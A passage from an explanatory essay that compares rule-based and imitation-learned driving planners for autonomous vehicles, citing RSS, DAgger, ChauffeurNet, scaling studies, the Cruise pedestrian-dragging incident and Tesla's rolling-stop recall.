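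Another experiment in the paper shows that one ranking can change which vehicle the car hits. The researchers made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle there more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which reduced the company's blame but made the impact faster.

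Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers alone, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. They regard every priority between groups of rules as open to discussion, except that human safety must come first.

### Comparing a rulebook with people's choices

Researchers can test whether a rulebook's priorities are reasonable by asking drivers. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) did this at Motional, another developer of autonomous vehicles. They built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them, many of them deliberately poor. Sixty-five people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America watched pairs of videos showing different manoeuvres in the same scenario, and picked the more reasonable manoeuvre in each pair. The participants made 40,560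 choices across 1,682 pairs.

Experts at the company had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, and put speed limits and lane keeping near the bottom. The researchers also trained several statistical models on the annotators' choices. These models used the same 14 violation scores as the rulebook, so the experiment compared two ways of weighing hand-written rules rather than comparing rules with a network that learns from raw recordings.

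The researchers combined the annotators' votes into one answer for each pair and counted how often each method agreed with it:

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it could not rank | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
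| Median human annotator | 84.1% |

The margins of error for the four methods are between two and four percentage points, so the rulebook did about as well as the simpler trained models, even though nobody had fitted it to the data. All the methods did worse where annotators disagreed. The rulebook with its decision tree matched the crowd on 87% of the pairs where annotators were nearly unanimous, but on only 57% of the pairs where they were almost evenly split.

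The random forest looks best in the table, but the overall percentages do not show how serious some mistakes are. In one pair, a car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. Both the random forest and the logistic regression ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better option. The rulebook could not make this mistake because its top rule forbids it.

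The rulebook made a different kind of mistake. In another pair, one car passed very close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the car that strayed. The rulebook ranked it lower because the rule about driving on the correct side outranks the rule about clearance, and a strict ranking ignores how small a breach is. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data.

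The annotators' choices also exposed faults in individual rules. The experts had set the clearance for pedestrians on the pavement so high that the rulebook favoured a car that changed lanes to give them more room. None of the 14 annotators agreed. The experts had also left out a rule on yielding to people at a crosswalk.

The study covers a small part of driving. The weather was always sunny, there were no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and other road users did not react to the car. Some of the videos did not clearly show whether a collision had happened. Agreement with a crowd is better evidence about courtesy and clearance than about safety.

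### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for avoiding collisions. They wanted a standard that anyone could inspect and every self-driving car would have to meet. In theory, there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules.

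The best-known RSS rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time.

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it responds, by which time its speed has risen to v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and the third term gives the longest distance it could then need to stop. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances.

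For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. The front car stops in 25 metres. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car needs another 55.1 metres to stop, so the required gap is about 40 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s², it needs another 36.75 metres, and the required gap falls to 22 metres.

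RSS comes with a mathematical proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), by other researchers, checked part of it with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and showed that cars following RSS don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes at least as hard as b_min, so it holds whether b_min is 4 or 6. Suppose an engineer chooses 6 and leaves a gap of 22 metres, but on a wet road the car manages only 4. It then needs about 65 metres to stop and has only 47, so it hits the car in front.

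A cautious engineer would choose 4, but the longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the RSS distance at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 of them an hour with the 40-metre gap and 2,700 with the 22-metre gap. In heavy traffic, other drivers will also move into a 40-metre gap, and the car has to drop back each time. Choosing between the two values means deciding how much risk of a rare collision is acceptable in return for better traffic flow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where RSS as a whole draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

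The formula for German motorways has nearly the same structure as RSS, but at the same speeds it requires a gap of 7 metres instead of 22 or 40, because the researchers assumed a faster reaction, harder braking and no acceleration before the car responds. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff of the Munich group, objects that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't come from any national law. That is true, but the 0.3-second reaction time in the motorway formula doesn't come from the German statute either.

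The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 addresses part of this problem. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about road users' movements that a safety model must take into account, and leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024, *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*). A developer that follows the standard has to state its assumptions openly, which at least lets a regulator dispute them.

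### The case for written rules

The best argument for written rules is that people can trace them to a source, check them and correct them. Maierhofer and colleagues list the relevant section of German law beside each formula. If the car leaves too small a gap, an investigator can trace the decision from the recorded distance to the formula, the numbers chosen for it and the statute. Salem and colleagues similarly propose recording the assumptions behind each manoeuvre, so reviewers can look for situations where an assumption fails.

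Checking a written rule does not require access to the planner. The motorway formulas use only a recording of where the vehicles went, so a regulator could apply them to a car driven by a neural network. Developers can also use RSS to limit what a learned planner does.

Rules are also quick to correct. If three seconds proves too short to restore a gap, an engineer can change it to four and rerun the same 2,500 recordings to see which vehicles now pass. The change doesn't affect the speed rule. A company whose vehicle has injured someone needs to explain what went wrong and show that it has fixed the cause, which is much easier with a written rule than with a trained network.

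### How written rules fail

Rules fail most obviously in cases that nobody wrote down. The Munich group's intersection rules assume that the car has a clear view, and they leave out buses, signals from police officers, pedestrians and cyclists, even though city junctions usually have pedestrians or cyclists. The group acknowledges these omissions and plans to add some of the missing cases.

Adding the missing cases can also be difficult. Salem and colleagues discuss a car approaching a marked pedestrian crossing. The car should stop for someone who is about to use the crossing. But a child may step into the road a few metres from the markings, believing they have right of way, where an adult would probably wait. Engineers can write a separate rule for children, but it depends on the car being able to recognise a child.

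More rules also mean more possible conflicts. NuTonomy used about 15 rules in 2019 and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs that may need ranking, and 200 rules form 19,900. NuTonomy planned to sort its rules into about a dozen groups and rank the groups. This considerably reduces the work, but makes it more likely that two rules end up in the wrong order in a situation nobody considered.

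Rules also tend to make cars too cautious. An engineer who is unsure how hard a car can brake will assume a low figure, and one who is unsure how much room a pedestrian needs will allow plenty. Engineers have good reason to err this way, because a collision leads to an investigation and a slow journey to a complaint at most. But together these choices can produce a car that leaves long gaps and changes lanes to avoid people standing on the pavement.

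### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

A sensible rule can also do harm when the car misjudges its circumstances. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over out of traffic. She was severely injured (Fortune, 2024).

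Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US regulator NHTSA, explains why the car moved. After a collision, one part of the software either pulled the car over or kept it still, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over.

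It is unclear from the filing how much of this software was hand-written and how much was learned. Either way, the system already had the right response available, and the car could have stayed where it was if the system had classified the collision correctly. A rule against moving with a person under the car would have helped only if the car could also detect the person.

Engineers could have reduced the danger by making the car stay still after a collision unless it had good evidence that nobody was underneath. A car with that default would not have dragged her, but it would also block traffic after many harmless scrapes, perhaps until a Cruise employee had checked the cameras. In hindsight the blocked traffic seems minor, but engineers had to choose the default before they knew which mistake the software would make.

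Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January. The report confirms the pull-over and the 20 feet of dragging, but it mainly concerns what the company told regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The lawyers said they left the safety of the vehicles to people with engineering expertise, so their report is weak evidence about the software. They reviewed a separate technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

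In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be between 2 and 20 such collisions over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. A test fleet could easily drive for years without having one. Once its engineers knew what to look for, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find the scale of the problem. It then updated the collision software and said the car would have stayed still with the update.

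## Teaching driving from recorded examples

Cruise's engineers had to decide in advance what a car should do after a collision. Teaching by example removes many such decisions, because a network can learn a following distance or a waiting time from the recorded drivers. But the method has its own faults, mainly because the network trains on situations that skilled drivers got into and then has to handle situations that result from its own driving.

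### From recordings to a driving network

Teaching by example begins with collecting demonstrations. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 447,000 hours (51 years) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who sit at the wheel of test vehicles. To keep the quality high, they left out every mile that the software had driven. They took 30-second clips from nearly six million trips and filtered out invalid and duplicate material. Each training example uses five seconds of traffic as the input and the next 11 seconds as the answer. A new example starts every 1.5 seconds, for a total of 541 million.

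Engineers also have to decide which recordings to keep and in what proportions. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset at Nvidia with 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They held the shares of motorway, night and wet-road driving steady, and tested the network in different regions from those it trained on, so that it couldn't score well by memorising a road. Still, 92% of the data showed a car keeping to its lane, 5% showed turns and 3% showed lane changes. An average over such data mostly measures lane keeping, so it can hide improvements in turns and lane changes. Adding side cameras hardly changed the overall error, but in one detailed comparison it reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%.

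The next step is to define the error that training should reduce. The average squared gap given earlier works badly when good drivers do different things. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half the recorded drivers passed it one metre to the left, and half passed it one metre to the right. If the network steers to a position *f*, its average squared gap is

½(f + 1)² + ½(f − 1)² = f² + 1

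This is smallest when *f* is zero, which takes the car straight into the box.

Baniodeh and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the network a fixed set of small movements to choose from. The network assigns each one a probability, much as a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the movement the driver made. The network can therefore give left and right a probability of one half each, and the software picks one of them.

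Training then proceeds by the small corrections described earlier, after which the network drives the car. On the road, each output moves the car and so changes the next input, whereas in training the next input comes from a recording regardless of the network's output.

### The case for copying people

Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla argues that people can't write down everything they know about making driving decisions. Understanding AI reports that he told a conference Tesla once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". He gave his reasons in an October 2025 post on X, which Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises. One of his examples is the large puddle described earlier, which the car can drive through or avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. He calls such choices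 "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. He thinks a network trained on human driving learns values that match people's.

To write a rule for the puddle, an engineer would need to weigh the depth of the water, the speed of the car, the length of clear road ahead and the type of centre line, and each of these affects how much the others matter. Drivers weigh them in a second without using numbers. If the recordings include many puddles, some with oncoming traffic and some without, a network can fit the drivers' trade-off directly. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the competitor Waymo, accepts part of this argument and told Understanding AI that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough for good driving.

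Elluswamy is persuasive about how hard the rule is to write, but less so about values, because people often drive in ways they wouldn't defend. The human data includes the drivers doing 70 on the 60 mph road, for example. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, and the company's software selects the most valuable samples, so the values the car learns also depend partly on that selection.

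In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Alex Kendall of Wayve argued that every drive includes something new, so no dataset can contain everything and the system has to generalise. On a drive just before the interview, the car had to work out whether to yield to a road worker who was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but didn't want to step into the road. Wayve trains one network on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor layouts, and Kendall credits this variety for how quickly the network adapts. Wayve gave journalists rides in central Tokyo four months after it first drove in the city, using a Nissan that was also new to the company.

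That is fast, but a press demonstration can't show how often the car would make a serious mistake with nobody at the wheel. Wayve also wants to supply many carmakers, so quick adaptation is a large part of what it is selling.

### How small errors build up

If a network steers slightly wrong, the car might end up 30 cm to the right of where a human would have been. The recorded drivers mostly stayed near the middle of the lane, so few demonstrations start from this position. The network is less accurate there, and its next error may take the car 60 cm off, where there are even fewer examples. The network's own driving causes this distribution shift.

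Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the network acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

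J(network) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

If ε = 0.001 and T = 600 (one minute at ten decisions a second), the extra cost can reach 360 out of a possible 600.

The square appears because a longer drive gives the network more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to spoil. The full 360 requires an unlucky pattern of errors, such as a 60% chance of an error at the first step and no chance afterwards, which still averages 0.001 over 600 steps. If the car never recovers, the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.6 × 600 = 360. It would be about 150 if the risk were the same at every step. Real cars recover from most small errors, so the formula gives a worst case.

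Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and the network trains on the recording. Then the network drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. Engineers add these answers to the dataset, retrain the network on all of it, and repeat. The network therefore receives demonstrations of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the bound becomes

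J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uεT + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the bounds compare as follows, leaving out the constant:

| Length of drive | Plain imitation, εT² | DAgger, εT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (T = 10) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 seconds (T = 100) | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 minute (T = 600) | 360 | 0.6 |

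The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε is an average over the situations that the successive networks got into, and copying an expert well in those may be harder. The value of u also depends on the mistake. It is small for a 30 cm drift, which a driver can correct in a second or two, and large for hitting a cyclist, which can't be undone. In the worst case u grows in proportion to T, and DAgger then has no advantage.

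The researchers tested the method on a kart-racing video game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were much alike and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, with about one lap per round. The expert's examples also lacked recoveries in a Super Mario game. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that stopped right against one had no example of how to get free.

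DAgger is harder to use with cars. A half-trained network has to drive badly to produce the mistakes that the expert corrects, which is dangerous on a public road. The expert also has to judge how far they would have turned the wheel in a situation created by the network's driving.

### Learning the wrong cue

A network can also learn to copy the right action by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. One network trains on images that show the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Another trains on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded drivers closely, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on, because braking and the light nearly always occur together in the recordings. When this network drives, the light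 stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The other network does brake, because it learned to respond to the road.

Extra information makes the driving worse here, the opposite of what most engineers would expect. The researchers reproduced the effect in simple video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the network then predicted an expert's moves more accurately in recordings it had not trained on, but it played worse.

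They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared a driving network that received the car's recent path as an input with one that did not. The network with the recent path predicted held-out driving better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs.

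Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so a network can score very well by using the car's recent motion to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. This fails when the right action changes, such as when a child runs into the road, and such moments make up a tiny share of the data.

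Engineers can remove the misleading input, as Naumann and colleagues did by leaving past motion out of their network. But the past is also useful, because a single image doesn't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb has just stopped or is about to step out. De Haan and colleagues suggest training one network that can work with any combination of its inputs hidden, and then finding out which combination lets it drive properly. They do this by asking an expert about situations where the versions disagree, or by letting the versions drive and comparing the results. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need no expert, but they must be able to choose the state in which each run starts. They applied the method to two simple control problems, one of them balancing a pole on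 a cart.

### ChauffeurNet

Waymo ran into both faults when it tried to train a planner by imitation. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on about 60 days of continuous human driving, cut into 26 to 30 million examples. The researchers made the task easier by letting other software handle perception. The network received a simple overhead drawing of the road, with nearby vehicles as boxes, and produced a path for a separate controller to follow.

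When trained by imitation alone, the car would get stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it, even when there was room to pass. The human drivers in the recordings had not collided with anything, so the car had no examples of collisions to learn from.

The researchers made several additions:

- **Artificial mistakes.** They took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. These examples supply some of the recoveries that DAgger would collect from an expert. They counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.
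- **Penalties for bad outcomes.** The training error now rose if the predicted path overlapped another road user or left the road. For a random half of the examples, the researchers switched off the reward for resembling the human and left only these penalties.
- **Hidden history.** In half the examples, they removed the car's past motion. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving by itself.

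They tested each version in simulation, on 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version with only the hidden history never recovered, and the full version always did. In the runs with a parked car, the full version collided 10% of the time and the others about half the time. In some of those runs, the car approached the parked car so fast that even a perfect driver might have hit it. However, in two of the runs behind a slow car, the full version was too aggressive and grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass.

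The full version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but the researchers admitted that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. It matched recorded human driving less closely than the plain imitation model did, but drove much better.

These additions brought back some of the work of writing rules. Waymo's engineers decided to penalise overlap with other vehicles, chose the size of the penalty, and decided that the car should return to its lane after a disturbance. They put these decisions into the training instead of the planner, so the decisions influence the finished network but don't guarantee that it will follow them.

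### Whether more data removes the faults

Sixty days of driving is a small dataset by current standards, so newer studies can test whether the faults came from too few examples.

The best evidence that scale helps comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who found that the training error of Waymo's models falls as a power law of the computing used, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. With more computing, the models also drove better in closed-loop simulation, where a model's actions affect the situations it faces next. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more of the computing to spend on training data. The researchers suspect that a model needs many examples to cover less common kinds of driving.

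Naumann and colleagues got a less encouraging result at Nvidia. They trained networks on datasets that doubled from 16 hours up to 8,192 and compared each predicted position three seconds ahead with the driver's real one. The error kept falling, but slowly. The last doubling, which added 4,096 hours, reduced it from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by 2.6%. They estimated how much further data each additional improvement would take:

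| Further cut in error | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

Their earlier estimates of this kind had mostly been too optimistic. A larger network helped considerably, reaching the smaller network's final accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

When the Nvidia networks drove in a simulator, the benefit of more data ended much earlier. The average distance before the car left the road increased with up to 256 hours of training data, then stayed at about one kilometre even with 32 times as much data. The tests took place on motorways with little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane.

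The two studies are hard to compare. Waymo's models received clean descriptions of nearby objects and had over 50 times as much data. Nvidia's networks trained on camera images of real roads but were tested on simulated ones, which may account for some of the failures. Nvidia's researchers altered the training images to look more like the simulator's, but the plateau remained. They attribute the plateau partly to the network reaching situations it had not trained on, and they suggest DAgger as one remedy.

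The worst-case formula shows why more accurate copying is a slow way to reduce compounding error. To lower the plain-imitation bound for a one-minute drive from 360 to 0.6, ε would have to fall by a factor of 600. Nvidia's error is a distance rather than a rate of mistakes, but it improves by only 2.6% when the data doubles, which is far from a 600-fold reduction. A very large fleet records some people drifting and correcting themselves, so its data is more varied than the expert laps in the kart game. These moments are still rare, and most additional hours show a car staying in its lane.

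Causal confusion also seems to persist with more training data. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained imitation networks on up to about 90,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Driving performance levelled off after roughly 20,000 scenes. The researchers then removed other vehicles from the simulated road at random, which ought to make driving easier. The networks drove worse, so they had apparently learned to rely on vehicles that should not have affected their driving.

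The team also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the networks' internal signals, where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the classifier succeeds, the signals contain that information in some form. More data made the networks better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside the network, its planned path usually became safer, so prediction, rather than planning, caused much of the problem. The networks were fairly small, and the scenes totaled only about 225 hours and included no traffic lights. A commercial system with far more data may do better.

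Current evidence suggests that more ordinary driving data makes both faults rarer but does not eliminate them. Data chosen to address them, such as recordings of recoveries, near-collisions and scenes where the obvious cue is misleading, probably helps more. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that developers can't "just pump more data in" and expect the errors to disappear. He thinks a car trained on unlimited data could drive anywhere, because the network could more or less look up each situation, but he considers this neither affordable nor technically feasible. Wayve instead searches its data for unusual events and situations its system handles badly, and trains on those.

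### Whose driving to copy

A network that copies its drivers perfectly will also copy their bad habits, so the choice of drivers matters. Waymo used its safety drivers in the scaling study, and Tesla uses its customers. For a privately owned car, the owner may seem the natural choice, and the car would then drive as aggressively or cautiously as its owner does.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want a car that drives the way they do. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the course in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving. The researchers also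 scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the gap to the car in front and the speed through turns.

Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. But on each task, 80 to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style people thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style.

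The preference also depended on the task, and was statistically clear in two of the four, a lane change around a slow car and a left turn at traffic lights. In another task, several people had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and on average they preferred a bolder style than their own. One of them rode in a car that was replaying their own driving and complained that it left more room than they would have.

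Fifteen students in a simulator that doesn't move are weak evidence about car buyers in general. They could choose only among the styles on offer, so the study can't show their ideal style. It also covers only people inside the car, and a cyclist or the driver behind might prefer a different style. Still, the study gives carmakers good reason not to assume from recordings of an owner's driving that the owner wants the car to drive the same way. Basu and colleagues conclude that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven, so a developer would have to find that out in some other way.

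## One manoeuvre programmed both ways: the stop sign

Most American states require drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, even when the junction is empty. Many drivers instead slow to walking pace, look around and carry on, which is known as a rolling stop. Tesla first programmed its cars to handle stop signs with written rules and later trained a network on human driving, so the two methods are easy to compare here.

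### Tesla's written rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to owners who were testing Full Self-Driving Beta, the earlier name of FSD (Supervised). It let the car roll through some all-way stops, which are junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla later had to describe the feature to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could roll through only if all seven of these conditions were true:

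1. The feature was on in the car's FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car then went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop.

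NHTSA could object to any item on this list. The filing gives figures for the speeds, but it doesn't define "relevant", "near" or "sufficient", so a regulator couldn't tell from it how far away a cyclist had to be.

Elon Musk defended the feature on Twitter, saying "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. The short stopping distance at low speed also partly supports his claim. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres a second, so if it responds in half a second and then brakes hard, it stops within about 1.6 metres.

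But a short stopping distance doesn't help a cyclist the car hasn't detected. The Drive points out that the conditions assume the car has correctly recognised the all-way stop, the speed limits and everyone nearby. If it mistook an ordinary junction for an all-way stop, it could roll out in front of traffic that had no reason to slow down.

Owners who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile could read in the car's menu that it "may perform rolling stops". Several Twitter users complained to NHTSA. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature and its operating limits. On 20 January, Tesla decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected cars through a software update. The filing calls the decision voluntary, though it came one day after the second meeting.

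NHTSA got the result it wanted ten days after the first meeting. The behaviour had a name and a list of conditions, and Tesla could switch it off without changing how the car behaved on a motorway. However, the feature had been on the road for 15 months by then, and written conditions are easy to inspect only after the company shares them.

Switching the feature off didn't guarantee that the cars would stop, because they still had to detect the sign and brake in time. In February 2023, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles with FSD Beta, and NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

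### How often people stop

Estimates of how many drivers stop fully vary widely, mostly because observers define a stop differently. Volunteers in Canada watched 1,923 vehicles at six junctions and counted 321 that rolled or didn't stop, which implies 83% stopped. The Fraser Valley News Network writer who reported the count (2019) strongly suspected the volunteers were too lenient.

Two older studies, listed in *Stop Sign Compliance* on a cycling-law website, found far fewer full stops. McKelvie (1986) found that 24.1% of cars stopped fully, but counted only those that stood still for two seconds, longer than the law requires. McKelvie and Schamer (1988) found that compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were present.

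Tesla's own figure is lower still. During a test drive that Musk streamed live in August 2023, he said that about 5% of drivers stop completely, and a colleague corrected him to 0.5%. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports this as the share of drivers who stop completely at all stop signs, which is different from the share of stops that are complete. A driver who stops fully 60% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of doing so at ten signs in a row, so Tesla's figure may be compatible with many full stops.

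The 15% figure is the most useful one for training because drivers' habits differ from the law at empty junctions. McKelvie's earlier study found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby and only slowed when the road seemed clear. This behaviour is close to the fourth condition on Tesla's list. A network trained on these drivers would probably learn something like the withdrawn feature, but a regulator could not read its conditions in a list, and Tesla could not switch it off.

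### Tesla's trained planner

The car in the live stream was running an unreleased build of version 12, the first FSD version with a trained planner. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* quotes Musk as saying that "there is no line of code that says stop at a stop sign". He said the car was just doing what people do.

Since people mostly roll through stop signs, Tesla had to intervene. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that Musk said the company had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Kothari doesn't describe the method, but presumably Tesla gave the network more examples of full stops or gave the existing ones more weight.

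It hadn't fully worked by then. At one junction, the car slowed for the stop sign but drove over the painted line and continued without stopping. The car was running a test version, so this is poor evidence about the cars customers drive now, but it does show how the task had changed since the recall. In 2022 Tesla could remove a feature, whereas in 2023 it had to train a network to drive differently from most of the people it had learned from.

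### How much a full stop has to count

An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. A company has recordings of 1,000 approaches to stop signs at empty junctions. In 980, the driver rolls through at 4 mph, and in the other 20, the driver stops. Nothing the network can detect in advance distinguishes the two groups.

Suppose the network has to predict the car's lowest speed at the junction, and training minimises the average squared error. The best single prediction is then the mean:

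(980 × 4 + 20 × 0) / 1000 = 3.92 mph

The 20 full stops have lowered the speed by 0.08 mph. To give them more influence, engineers can count each one *m* times in the training error. The prediction becomes

3920 / (980 + 20m)

The prediction falls below 0.5 mph only if 980 + 20m exceeds 7,840, so *m* must be greater than 343. The 20 stops then account for seven-eighths of the training error's total weight. No multiplier brings the prediction to exactly zero, because the rolls always keep the average slightly above it. A multiplier of 49 gives a prediction of 2 mph, but none of the recorded drivers went through at that speed.

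A network that picks the more common action, "roll" or "stop", avoids this averaging. It stops when 20*m* exceeds 980, so the car always rolls when the multiplier *m* is below 49 and always stops when it is above 49. If the network instead picks each action at random according to its probability, it stops half the time at a multiplier of 49 and needs a multiplier of 4,851 to stop 99 times in 100.

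The multiplier depends heavily on how many people stop in the first place:

| Full stops in the recordings | Prediction without a multiplier | Multiplier to get below 0.5 mph | Multiplier for "stop" to become commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.40 mph | about 40 | about 6 |
| 2% | 3.92 mph | 343 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 3.98 mph | 1,393 | 199 |

A company therefore has to measure full stops accurately before it can choose a multiplier, and the surveys above don't agree even roughly.

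The simplest alternative is to delete the examples in which drivers roll through the stop sign. The drivers in the remaining examples all stop, so the network has nothing else to copy, but the company now has 20 examples instead of 1,000.

### What the remedies do elsewhere

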